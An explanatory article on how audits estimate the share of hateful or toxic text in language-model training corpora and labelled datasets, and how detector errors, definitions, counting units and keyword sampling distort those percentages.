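# Measuring Bias in Text Datasets by the Share of Harmful Content, and the Limits of Such Figures

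## What the share of harmful text in a dataset is meant to show

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it copied from the web, and some of that text is hateful or violent. Researchers who audit these collections often report a single percentage, such as the share of pages that contain hate speech. A single figure is appealing because it fits in a table and seems to show how biased the collection is, and perhaps how biased a model trained on it will be.

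Two audits of Common Crawl, a web archive that releases monthly snapshots and has been used to train many language models, reported very different shares of harmful text. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) flagged roughly 4 to 6% of the pages in its sample for hate speech, while *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) put hateful or violent content at 0.2%. The first figure is at least twenty times the second, and the web is unlikely to have changed that much in four years. Both figures can be reasonable, mostly because the two teams defined the content differently and used different tools to find it, so the percentages do not measure the same thing.

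### Corpora, labelled datasets and detectors

A language model first learns from a body of text called its pretraining corpus. During pretraining, the model predicts missing or upcoming words and is adjusted when it gets them wrong. This doesn't require anyone to label pages as hateful or harmless, and there are too many pages for people to label them all. The Common Crawl snapshot of late 2020 held 2.6 billion pages, which would take one person nearly 5,000 years to read at one page a minute without stopping.

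A labelled dataset is a much smaller set of texts, perhaps a few thousand social media comments, each of which someone has labelled as, for example, "hate speech" or "not hate speech". Developers use labelled datasets to train and test classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoUnD Framework* that labels give an auditor somewhere to start looking for unfairness. Methods for auditing an unlabelled corpus, which lacks this starting point, are less systematic.

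To audit a pretraining corpus, researchers need a detector, which is any automatic means of labelling text, such as a list of offensive words, a trained classifier, or a language model with written instructions. They choose a unit to count, such as a page, sentence, comment or token (the word fragment that language models process). They then run the detector over the corpus or a sample of it and divide the number of flagged units by the total number checked. They use this figure, the labelled proportion, to estimate the prevalence, which is the true share of units that meet the definition.

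Demand for such figures is growing. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a standard "Data Safety Report Card" for pretraining datasets that shows how often several categories of harmful content occur per million tokens. The EU AI Act has a related requirement. Díaz and colleagues cite an annex under which providers of general-purpose models must document, among other things, how they detect identifiable biases in their data.

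### How a detector's errors change the count

Suppose a corpus has 10 million web pages, of which 50,000, or 0.5%, contain hate speech. A real auditor wouldn't know beforehand how many pages are hateful, but fixing the number here makes the effect of a detector easy to follow. This detector catches 80% of the hateful pages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
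|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Page contains hate speech | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Page contains no hate speech | 99,500 | 9,850,500 | 9,950,000 |
| Total | 139,500 | 9,860,500 | 10,000,000 |

Three rates describe the detector's performance:

- **Recall** is the share of truly harmful units that the detector flags: 40,000 out of 50,000, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless units that it flags: 99,500 out of 9,950,000, or 1%.
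- **Precision** is the share of flagged units that are truly harmful: 40,000 out of 139,500, or about 29%.

The labelled proportion is 139,500 out of 10 million pages, or 1.4%, nearly three times the true prevalence. Harmless pages outnumber hateful ones by 199 to 1, so even a 1% false positive rate mislabels about twice as many pages as there are hateful pages in the corpus.

Precision is the rate most likely to mislead, because it depends on the mix of texts as well as on the detector. On a test set of 5,000 hateful and 5,000 harmless pages, the same detector flags 4,000 hateful pages and only 50 harmless ones, so its precision is almost 99%. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure, but an auditor who applied it to the web corpus would believe that nearly every flagged page was hateful when fewer than a third were.

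Errors can also cancel out. A detector that flagged only 25,000 of the hateful pages, along with 25,000 harmless ones, would give a labelled proportion of exactly 0.5%. The total would be correct even though half of the flagged pages were harmless. This matters a great deal to anyone who then deletes the flagged pages or studies which people they mention. The only way to discover such errors is to compare the detector's output with reference labels, which are careful human judgements on a sample of the same kind of text.

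### Amount, representation and association

Even a perfect count of hateful pages describes only one aspect of a corpus. Díaz and colleagues organise audits around who is in the data, what content is in it, and how the two are associated. Each question needs its own dataset-level statistic, a number that summarises the whole collection.

The share of harmful text measures how much of a dataset is harmful. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports it for two corpora. The BabyLM corpus, which is meant to resemble a child's experience of language, contains about 100 million words from sources such as speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia. The other corpus is a reconstruction of the text used to train BERT, an influential early language model. Classifiers labelled 3.12% of BabyLM sentences as toxic, compared with 0.95% for the BERT text, and 0.55% as hate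 speech, compared with 0.34%.

Representation is a matter of how often groups appear at all. In the same two corpora, Trhlik and colleagues counted words that refer to men and to women. Male terms made up 2.07% of the BabyLM corpus and female terms 1.03%; in the BERT text the figures were 1.83% and 1.30%. Deleting every hateful sentence would not necessarily narrow these gaps and might even widen them. Meta's report on its own model, *Llama 2* (2023), gives counts of pronouns and identity terms alongside a toxicity figure (about 0.2% of documents). It explains that the developers left the toxic text in partly because aggressive filtering could accidentally remove some demographic groups from the data.

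Association concerns which things occur together. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, examined Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of documents that mentioned it and looked for male and female words in the same sentences as the occupation. Only 28 occupations were more strongly associated with female words than with male words, and "homemaker" had the strongest female association, at 84.8%. None of the sentences behind this pattern need be hateful, so a hate-speech detector could flag none of them.

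For hate speech, the relevant figure is the group association, which is how much more often the label occurs in texts that mention, or come from, one group than in other texts. Suppose 400,000 pages of the invented corpus mention a particular minority. If 2,000 of those pages contain hate speech, the rate is 0.5%, the same as in the rest of the corpus. If 20,000 do, the rate is 5%, while the remaining 9.6 million pages include 30,000 with hate speech, a rate of about 0.3%. Hate speech is then sixteen times as common on pages that mention the minority as on other pages. Both cases have 50,000 pages with hate speech in total, so an audit that reported only the overall share would give 0.5% for each.

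### Several meanings of "bias"

All of these figures measure bias in some sense, but the word has several senses, and researchers often don't say which they mean. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they used "racial bias" for quite different behaviours. In one case, names associated with African Americans lay closer to unpleasant words in a system's numerical representation of language. In another, a program that rates the emotional intensity of sentences gave different scores depending on the names in them. In a third, toxicity detectors rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive. This last problem affects the people who write the text, even if no one has written about them.

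The survey by Blodgett and her co-authors, which complained that papers lacked a working definition of "bias", seems to have changed less than one might hope. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers from before and after the survey and found no working definition in 155 of them. Of those 155, 94 appeared in the five years after the survey. Ghosh and Wilson also trace how the word's meaning shifted from a slant, as in cloth cut on the diagonal or an unevenly weighted bowling ball, to a distortion in statistics, and then to unfair discrimination by computer systems.

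Distinguishing three senses of "bias" helps in interpreting a figure about a dataset. One is statistical bias, a systematic error in a measurement. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of measuring a person's height many times with a ruler. The average settles on the true height if the ruler is not statistically biased. If someone has sawn off the ruler's first centimetre, the average will be wrong however many times the measurement is repeated. The detector in the table above has the same problem, because running it on more pages brings the result closer to 1.4%, not to the true share of 0.5%.

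Skewed representation is a property of the text. For example, male words may outnumber female ones two to one, or hate speech may mostly target one minority. Neither better measurement nor a better learning algorithm removes such a skew. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) argue that, for medical images, even a "perfect" model with no error on its training data would reflect the bias in that data.

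Unequal treatment is something a system does to people. Blodgett and colleagues distinguish allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans some groups or fails to recognise they exist.

Bias in one of these senses can easily exist without the others. An audit that correctly put the harmful share of the invented corpus at 0.5% would have no statistical error, even if hate speech were sixteen times as common on pages about one minority. Neither figure would show whether a model trained on those pages would turn down loan applicants from that minority.

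### From a percentage to the treatment of people

Reading the share of text labelled harmful as a sign of unfairness relies on three assumptions. The labelled share has to reflect how much of the text is actually harmful, that amount has to shape what the model learns, and what the model learns has to affect how it treats people. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should state and test the assumptions connecting a measurement to what it stands for before they use the result. Each of the three assumptions here needs separate evidence.

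Estimating the prevalence of harmful text from the share a detector labels as harmful requires reference labels and error rates. In the invented corpus, an auditor can work back from the labelled share of 1.4% to the prevalence of 0.5% only by knowing the detector's recall and false positive rate on pages like those in the corpus.

Linking the share of harmful text in a corpus to what a model learns requires evidence from trained models, and there is good reason to think that the corpus matters. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of language models from successive stages of training. The tests used paired sentences, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it, and measured how often the model gave the stereotype the higher probability. From early in training, models tended to favor the stereotype more strongly where the stereotyped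 words appeared together more often in the corpus. This is a measure of word association, however, not of the amount of harmful text. The study also compared models whose training data differed by one source. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on two tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the same tests, which an auditor could not have predicted from a single percentage of harmful text.

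An experiment by Trhlik and colleagues comes closer to testing the share itself. They trained small models on versions of the BabyLM corpus from which they had tried to eliminate toxic sentences. Deleting these sentences clearly lowered the models' scores on stereotype tests, and did so more than deleting the same number of harmless sentences, so the toxic content did play a part. But when a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences in inoffensive form, the scores dropped only slightly, even though both methods aimed at a toxic share of zero. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own style and biases. The experiment covered only small models and stereotype tests, but it casts some doubt on using the share to predict what a model will learn.

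The link between what a model has learned and how it treats people looks weaker still. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite. When the models guessed social status from a surname alone, seven of the eight rated elite names significantly higher than common ones. The models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships and similar opportunities who had identical qualifications but different surnames. For five models, the difference in scores between elite and common names was too small to matter by a standard fixed in advance, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Gemini 3.6 Flash showed the widest gap when guessing status and practically none when scoring applicants.

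Across the eight models, the strength of the association did not reliably predict the effect on decisions (correlation = 0.20, p = 0.63), but eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence. They compared hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation between measures of bias inside the model and bias in applications.

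Downstream fairness is how equally a trained model treats groups in the task people use it for, so evidence of it has to come from that task. A test of a hiring tool could compare its responses to applications that differ only in the name. A test of a filter for abusive comments could compare how often it wrongly deletes harmless comments by each group of users.

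## Defining the harmful content and the unit to be counted

Counting hateful pages requires deciding what makes a page hateful, and published definitions differ. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions from research papers, social media policies, official documents and chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. Four of them appear in almost every definition: a form of communication, a target, malevolent content, and a link between the attack and a characteristic attributed to the target's group, such as religion.

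### Hateful, offensive, toxic and topical text

A link to a group separates hateful text from text that is merely offensive. Calling a stranger an idiot is offensive, while calling someone an idiot for being Muslim is also hateful. Melis and colleagues therefore treat all hate speech as offensive language, but not all offensive language as hate speech.

"Toxic" is a less settled term. Perspective API, a scoring tool used by many platforms and researchers, applies it to rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. It has a separate label, "identity attack", for comments that target someone because of their identity. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that 9.1% of a sample of 100,000 sentences from a corpus of books counted as toxic by Perspective's scores. Mendu and colleagues use the word for text that promotes or enables harm. Their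 definition includes a courteous guide to financial fraud and excludes a rude quarrel between football fans, whereas Perspective's does the opposite.

Topical text deals with a harmful subject without promoting the harm. News reports about riots and advice on preventing suicide are topical. Such pages often use many of the same words as toxic ones.

Moving the boundary between these categories can change a count far more than a modest improvement in the detector would. Suppose the invented corpus of 10 million pages has 50,000 pages with hate speech, 150,000 that are offensive without attacking a group, and 250,000 that report or discuss hate. The harmful share is 0.5% if only the hate speech pages count, 2% if the offensive pages are added, and 4.5% if the pages that report or discuss hate are also included.

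The harmful share of a real dataset can change with the definition of harm. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested detectors on four hate speech datasets, including HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab. Of its 1,924 test posts, 594 are labelled "hate speech", 548 "offensive" and 782 "normal". The harmful share is 31% if only hate speech counts and 59% if offensive posts count too. Detectors also struggle with this boundary. GPT-6 Sol, the best of the models without special training, labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate speech.

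Definitions also differ on who can be a target and how severe an attack must be. One of the four datasets excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another covers hostility towards anyone over an innate characteristic. On severity, *Alignment Inertia* (2026) sets out two moderation policies as instructions for language models. Under the permissive policy, a moderator removes only content that explicitly dehumanises people and may leave slurs without that intent. Under the restrictive policy, the moderator removes any slur, whatever the intent, and removes content when in doubt. A slur used as a casual insult would therefore count as harmful only under the restrictive policy.

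### Five harms in three corpora

Mendu and colleagues built their audit around the difference between toxic and topical text. They labelled each page safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm (such as suicide and eating disorders). They used GPT-4o with written instructions to label one million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The last two are filtered corpora derived from Common Crawl.

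| Harm | Toxic: Common Crawl | Toxic: C4 | Toxic: FineWeb | Topical: Common Crawl | Topical: C4 | Topical: FineWeb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
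| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Sexual content makes up more than half of the toxic share in Common Crawl. Quoting the total of 4.1% as the share of hate speech would overstate that share about twentyfold.

Common Crawl has the largest share of toxic pages, with FineWeb close behind and C4 well below both. If topical pages were counted together with toxic ones, the shares would be about 14.5% for FineWeb, 8.9% for C4 and 7.5% for Common Crawl, so Common Crawl would look best instead of worst. (These sums assume that few pages are topical for one harm and toxic for another.) For hate and violence alone, the combined shares would be 3.8% for FineWeb, 3.1% for C4 and 1.4% for Common Crawl, although the three datasets have nearly identical shares of pages that are toxic for that harm.

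Much of this is due to the filters. Mendu and colleagues found that Common Crawl has relatively more shopping pages, which the quality filters behind C4 and FineWeb tend to remove. The remaining text has a higher proportion of pages on news, health, law and similar subjects, and therefore a higher proportion that discuss harm. A developer who chose training data by the merged figure would avoid FineWeb largely because more of its pages discuss harm.

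The scheme covers only English pages and makes no allowance for taboos specific to a culture. The researchers give the example of a page recommending head massages, which might offend readers who regard the head as sacred.

### How far a written definition can settle hard cases

A definition can specify how to treat quoted slurs, news reports of hate, and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. Among the datasets that Paschalides and colleagues compared, HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test hate speech detectors, explicitly treats reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hate as harmless. The definition for another, Measuring Hate Speech, mentions neither, so anyone who adopted it would have to make their own rules for these cases.

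Written rules work best for quotations, because the text usually shows what the writer is doing. Philosophers distinguish between using a word, as in "Bananas have a peel", and mentioning it, as in "'Bananas' has seven letters". Similarly, one writer can claim that a minority is greedy, and another can repeat the claim to trace it to a medieval stereotype. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of replies to hate speech. When asked to detect hate speech, it labelled 9% of these replies as hateful.

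Newer models seem to do better, at least on tidy examples. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 out of 1 on HateCheck, which includes replies that quote or reject hate, but only 0.776 on the real posts in HateXplain.

News reports are harder to classify. Mendu and colleagues count a page that merely reports a hateful statement as topical, but such pages were a major source of their detector's errors on hate and violence. The rule is clear, but applying it requires judging the writer's purpose. A page might repeat a politician's insults for ten paragraphs and add one disapproving line at the end. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), practical definitions avoid the problem of hidden intent because they depend on whether a reader would reasonably take the text to endorse hostility. This helps, although reasonable readers can still disagree.

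Searching for words also fails to separate pages that promote a harmful claim from pages that reject it or report on it. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, searched part of a version of FineWeb for the phrase "vaccines cause autism". The top results included pages promoting the claim, a page answering it with "No", and a report of a court ruling against it.

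Whether a reclaimed slur is hateful can depend on who wrote it, which the text may not show. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women. They asked members of these communities whether they would want each post reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. For the slurs against Black and LGBTQIA+ people, the annotators tended to want fewer posts reported when they assumed that the author belonged to the group. Even with the same assumption about the author, they often disagreed. A web corpus rarely records who wrote a page, and a definition of harmful content cannot supply that information.

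Adding a rule about reclaimed slurs can also make a moderation model more lenient towards derogatory ones. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language did not violate its hate speech policy. Its score for recognising reclaimed slurs rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the probability it assigned to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for posts with reclaimed slurs and 0.06 for posts with derogatory ones. Chance and Chang concluded that the model had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. In an audit, the same rule could lower the count of harmful posts partly because the model misses real hate speech.

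The results of Paschalides and colleagues suggest a wider problem with giving models definitions. Across six model configurations, adding a dataset's own definition and label descriptions changed between 2.8% and 28% of the models' labels. In 28 comparisons, agreement with the human labels improved significantly in eight, worsened significantly in eight and showed no clear change in the other 12. The human labels may not follow the written definition perfectly, so lower agreement doesn't prove that a model ignored it. Still, an auditor can't assume that a detector applies a definition just because the definition is in its instructions.

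Some pages will be borderline however the definition is worded. Experts can disagree even when they apply criminal law, as *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out, although many cases are clear. It makes sense to count the borderline pages separately. If the invented corpus had 10,000 undecidable pages on top of the 50,000 clear cases, the harmful share would be reported as a range from 0.5% to 0.6%.

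### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Someone also has to decide whether annotators should apply a written rule, regardless of their own views, or say what they personally think. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive labelling and the second descriptive labelling.

To compare the approaches, the researchers had three groups of 20 people in the UK label the same 200 tweets. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and had detailed guidelines to consult. The third was asked the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

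On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the group giving personal opinions scored 0.20, the group with the short definition scored 0.15, and the group with detailed guidelines scored 0.78. The researchers chose tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But the experiment suggests that people given a one-line definition still rely mostly on their own opinions.

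A prescriptive share is an estimate of how much text breaks a particular rule. Labels can be wrong, and someone who knows the rule well can correct them. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three trained native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's own policy, and the lead researcher reviewed every tweet that any of them had marked as hateful. The share measures how much content broke Twitter's policy at the time, whether or not the policy was a good one. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can neglect the views of marginalised people who had no part in writing them.

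A descriptive share estimates how much text a particular population finds hateful, so it depends on who takes part and how the auditor combines their answers. Suppose 20 people each read the same 1,000 pages. All 20 consider three of the pages hateful, and four of the 20 consider another 40 hateful. The share is 0.3% by majority vote, but the average reader finds 1.1% of the pages hateful, and at least one reader finds 4.3% of them hateful. All three figures are correct summaries of the same opinions. A strict rule would instead have to classify each of the 40 disputed pages as either hateful or not hateful.

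### Pages, sentences and tokens

The choice of unit can change a share just as much, even when everyone agrees on what is hateful. Suppose 0.1% of the sentences in a corpus are hateful and every page has 50 sentences. If hateful sentences occur independently, the chance that a page has none is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1%, so about 4.9% of pages contain at least one. Under the same assumption, if a fraction p of sentences is hateful and each page has n sentences, the share of pages with at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

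Real hateful sentences are unlikely to be independent, because someone who writes one will often write another on the same page. This clustering lowers the share of pages affected, since the same number of hateful sentences is spread over fewer pages. With 50 sentences per page, the invented corpus has 500 million sentences, of which 500,000 are hateful. If every hateful sentence is on a page of its own, 5% of pages are affected. If each affected page contains ten hateful sentences, there are 50,000 such pages, or 0.5%. If the affected pages contain nothing but hateful sentences, they make up 0.1% of the corpus. Converting a share of sentences into a share of pages therefore requires knowing how the sentences cluster.

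The share of pages counted as harmful also depends on page length. If 0.1% of sentences were hateful and spread at random, about 1% of ten-sentence pages would contain hate speech, compared with 39% of 500-sentence pages. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten corpora for toxic language and counted a document as toxic if it contained at least one match. Its word list flagged 16.6% of documents in S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, and 13.8% in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. But the median paper was about seven times as long as the median web page, and S2ORC had only 136 offensive terms per million tokens, compared with about 477 in OpenWebText. A classifier that checked each sentence also flagged a larger share of documents in OpenWebText, so the scientific papers probably looked worse on the word list mainly because they were longer.

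Counting pages suits someone who plans to filter a corpus by deleting whole pages, because the share of hateful pages is the share that would be deleted. Pages also preserve the context needed to recognise a quotation or a news report. A detector given only one sentence from a report may find a slur without the words that attribute it to someone else. Counting sentences shows how much of a page is hateful and makes it easier to compare corpora whose pages differ in length.

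Tokens are usually the better unit for describing the content a model is trained on. Models train on tokens, so a long page has more weight than a short one. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) measured toxicity in the training data for DeepMind's model Gopher by scoring short passages, sampled by number of tokens to match the weight each source had in training. The average book in the data had 120,000 tokens, whereas documents from the web, news and Wikipedia averaged fewer than 1,000. Counting each document once would have given a book the same weight as a web page.

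Even a share of tokens needs a precise description. In the version of the invented corpus with ten hateful sentences on each affected page, those sentences contain about 0.1% of all tokens if they are of average length, while the pages they appear on contain 0.5%.

Repeated documents complicate all of these units. Elazar and colleagues found that exact duplicates made up 49% of documents in RedPajama and 66% in The Pile, whose creators deliberately repeated some sources, but practically none in C4. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 hateful pages in the invented corpus are copies of a single page and no other page has a duplicate. Hate speech then appears on 0.5% of all pages but only 0.3% of distinct ones. The lower figure is right for describing how many different hateful pages the corpus contains. But training a model on the corpus without removing duplicates would expose it to the repeated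 page 20,000 times, so an estimate of its exposure should count every copy.

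## Choosing which texts to label

Once an auditor has a definition and a unit, they have to choose which texts to label, because annotators can't read all 10 million pages of the invented corpus. The method of choosing often affects the resulting share more than the corpus does.

To draw a simple random sample, the auditor numbers the pages and has a computer pick numbers at random, so every page has the same chance of selection. If the labels are right, the hateful share of the sample estimates the prevalence in the corpus. But hate speech is rare, so annotators spend nearly all their time on harmless pages. A random sample of 2,000 pages from the invented corpus would contain about ten hateful pages. Many creators of labelled datasets therefore search for words that often occur in hate speech, such as slurs or the names of frequently attacked groups, and label only the matches.

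### How a keyword search changes the share

Suppose a keyword search matches 100,000 pages of the invented corpus, and 15,000 of them are hateful.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total | Hateful share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contains a keyword | 15,000 | 85,000 | 100,000 | 15% |
| Contains no keyword | 35,000 | 9,865,000 | 9,900,000 | 0.35% |
| Whole corpus | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.5% |

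A dataset made from the matches would be 15% hateful, thirty times the prevalence in the corpus, even if the annotators never made a mistake. It would also miss 35,000 hateful pages, or 70% of them. Labelling more of the matches would fix neither problem. A shorter list of only the worst slurs might match 5,000 pages, 4,000 of them hateful, and the share would rise to 80% with no change in the corpus.

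An auditor can get back to the true figure by also sampling pages without keywords. Matching pages make up 1% of the corpus and the rest 99%, so the prevalence is 0.01 × 15% + 0.99 × 0.35%, or about 0.5%. Most of that total comes from the pages without keywords, where hate speech is even harder to find, so the search saves less work than it seems to. (Picking pages by a detector's scores calls for similar weighting.)

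*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) gathered 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a location in Nigeria, and had annotators apply the same guidelines to tweets chosen in four ways. The last column shows how many of the hateful tweets in each sample contained none of the 134 keywords used for the first sample.

| How the tweets were chosen | Tweets with a majority label | Hateful | Hateful tweets without a keyword |
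|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainly by keyword | 1,607 | 33% | 7.5% |
| By a detector retrained after each round of labels | 2,405 | 25% | 72.5% |
| Highest scores from ten detectors | 1,965 | 50% | 70.8% |
| At random | 29,999 | 0.16% | 93.8% |

The hateful share of the keyword sample is about 200 times that of the random sample. The random sample contained only about 48 hateful tweets, so the 93.8% figure is rough, but searching for these keywords would clearly have missed most of the hate speech.

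Choosing texts by keyword distorts the share much less when the label is common. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) labelled YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria according to whether they referred to gender at all, hatefully or not. The share that did was 66% among comments found by keyword and between 23.8% and 35.0% in the random samples from the three countries. A share that starts at a third can at most triple, while one that starts at a fraction of a percent can grow by a much larger factor.

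### Hateful shares in published datasets

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 73 whose creators searched by keyword and 26 whose creators focused on people or platforms likely to attract hate. Many of the datasets combined several methods.

Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, list seven Twitter datasets, all gathered by keyword or hashtag, in which between 5.8% and 31.6% of tweets are hateful. These shares are very unlikely to reflect the real imbalance on Twitter, although Zhang and Luo thought they did. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) puts the prevalence of abuse "in the wild" at probably less than 1%, depending on the community.

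Decisions made after the search can also change the share. The dataset at the low end of that range, with 5.8% hate speech, consists mostly of tweets labelled offensive but not hateful. In *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2020) dropped the offensive tweets to get a clean contrast between hateful and harmless text. That left 1,404 hateful tweets and 7,875 others, raising the hateful share to about 15%.

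Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six well-known datasets and found that none was a purely random sample. The creators of three had started with a random sample and then increased the number of abusive posts, for instance by adding posts from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. In these datasets, between 9.6% and 31.9% of posts were abusive. The creators of the other three had chosen topics or search terms likely to turn up abuse, and between 14.3% and 58.1% of posts were abusive. The dataset with the highest share came from Facebook pages on contentious subjects.

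The choice of texts also affects what the abuse is about and who wrote it. One of the six, a Twitter dataset by Waseem and Hovy, has many tweets about women as football commentators. The words most strongly associated with abuse in it include "commentator", "football" and "announcer", none of which is abusive. One account wrote 99% of its racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of its sexist ones. In another dataset, nearly 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. An auditor who treated that figure as typical of the web would mostly be measuring how the dataset's creators had searched for posts. A classifier trained on such data can also learn associations that result from how the texts were collected.

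Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that the six datasets came from different websites, which might explain the differences. They sampled two large collections of comments, both at random and by contentious topic. In the collection from Wikipedia discussion pages, 9.46% of the random comments were abusive, compared with 6.15% of those that mentioned contentious topics. In the other, from a news commenting platform, the figures were 8.11% and 9.28%. Only a narrow search for the name "Trump" raised the share noticeably, to 13.62%.

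The objection is a good one, so keywords can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between two datasets. But Razo and Kübler searched for broad, inoffensive topic words such as "immigration", not slurs, and the Wikipedia collection already contained extra abuse from blocked users. Their results are consistent with the Nigerian ones if the effect of a search depends on how closely its words are tied to hate. Choosing a website is also part of collecting a dataset, so the share of harmful content reflects the creators' choices whether the gap comes from the keywords or the website.

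### Measuring what a word list misses

Some hateful posts contain no hateful word. Wiegand and colleagues give the example "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman".

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, proposed a measure of how far a dataset reaches beyond a list of known hate words. If N is the number of hateful posts in the dataset and H is the number of those that contain a listed word, then

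relative coverage = 100 × (N − H) / H.

A dataset made only of posts that match the list has N equal to H, so its relative coverage is zero. A dataset that combined random and keyword sampling had a relative coverage of 10.4%. Rahman and colleagues built their own dataset by running several detectors over a random collection of tweets and labelling a selection of those with high scores. Its relative coverage was 14.6%, and 14.1% of its tweets were hateful.

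Relative coverage is easy to misread. Rahman and colleagues describe it as a percentage of the hateful posts, but the formula divides by only the hateful posts with a listed word. A score of 14.6% therefore means that about 12.7% of the hateful posts had no such word. In the invented corpus, 35,000 hateful pages have no keyword and 15,000 have one, so the relative coverage is 233%, which makes little sense as a share. It is easier to understand that 70% of the hateful pages have no keyword.

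The result also depends on the list. Rahman and colleagues used one so broad that 64% of the non-hateful tweets in their test set contained a word from it. A broad list catches most hate speech, so little is left to count outside it. The Nigerian list was far shorter, and nearly all the hate speech in the random sample contained none of its keywords. Researchers can use relative coverage to compare datasets checked against the same list, but it doesn't show how much hate speech the creators missed in the wider corpus.

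### A random sample of one day on Twitter

The most thorough attempt to avoid these problems is HateDay (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset drawn from all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. The researchers removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries whose users tweet mostly in English (Kenya, Nigeria, India and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

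Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following detailed guidelines, and the majority decided. Before starting, they practised on batches of 100 posts until they agreed closely enough. All three gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets. Most tweets are plainly harmless and easy to agree on, so this figure is higher than the agreement on hate speech.

Across the 12 samples, an average of 0.7% of tweets were hateful. The share was 0.2% in Kenya, 0.3% in Nigeria, 0.3% for Indonesian, 1.0% for German and 1.7% in India. (The paper elsewhere counts 430 hateful Indian tweets, which would be 2.15%, so the Indian figure is a little uncertain.) Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

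The targets also varied. In German, 66% of the hate speech targeted political groups, while 41% of the hate speech in India was about religion, mostly Islam. In eight of the 12 samples, political hate was much more prominent than in datasets researchers had built for the same language or country. Those researchers had mostly decided in advance which kinds of hate to look for.

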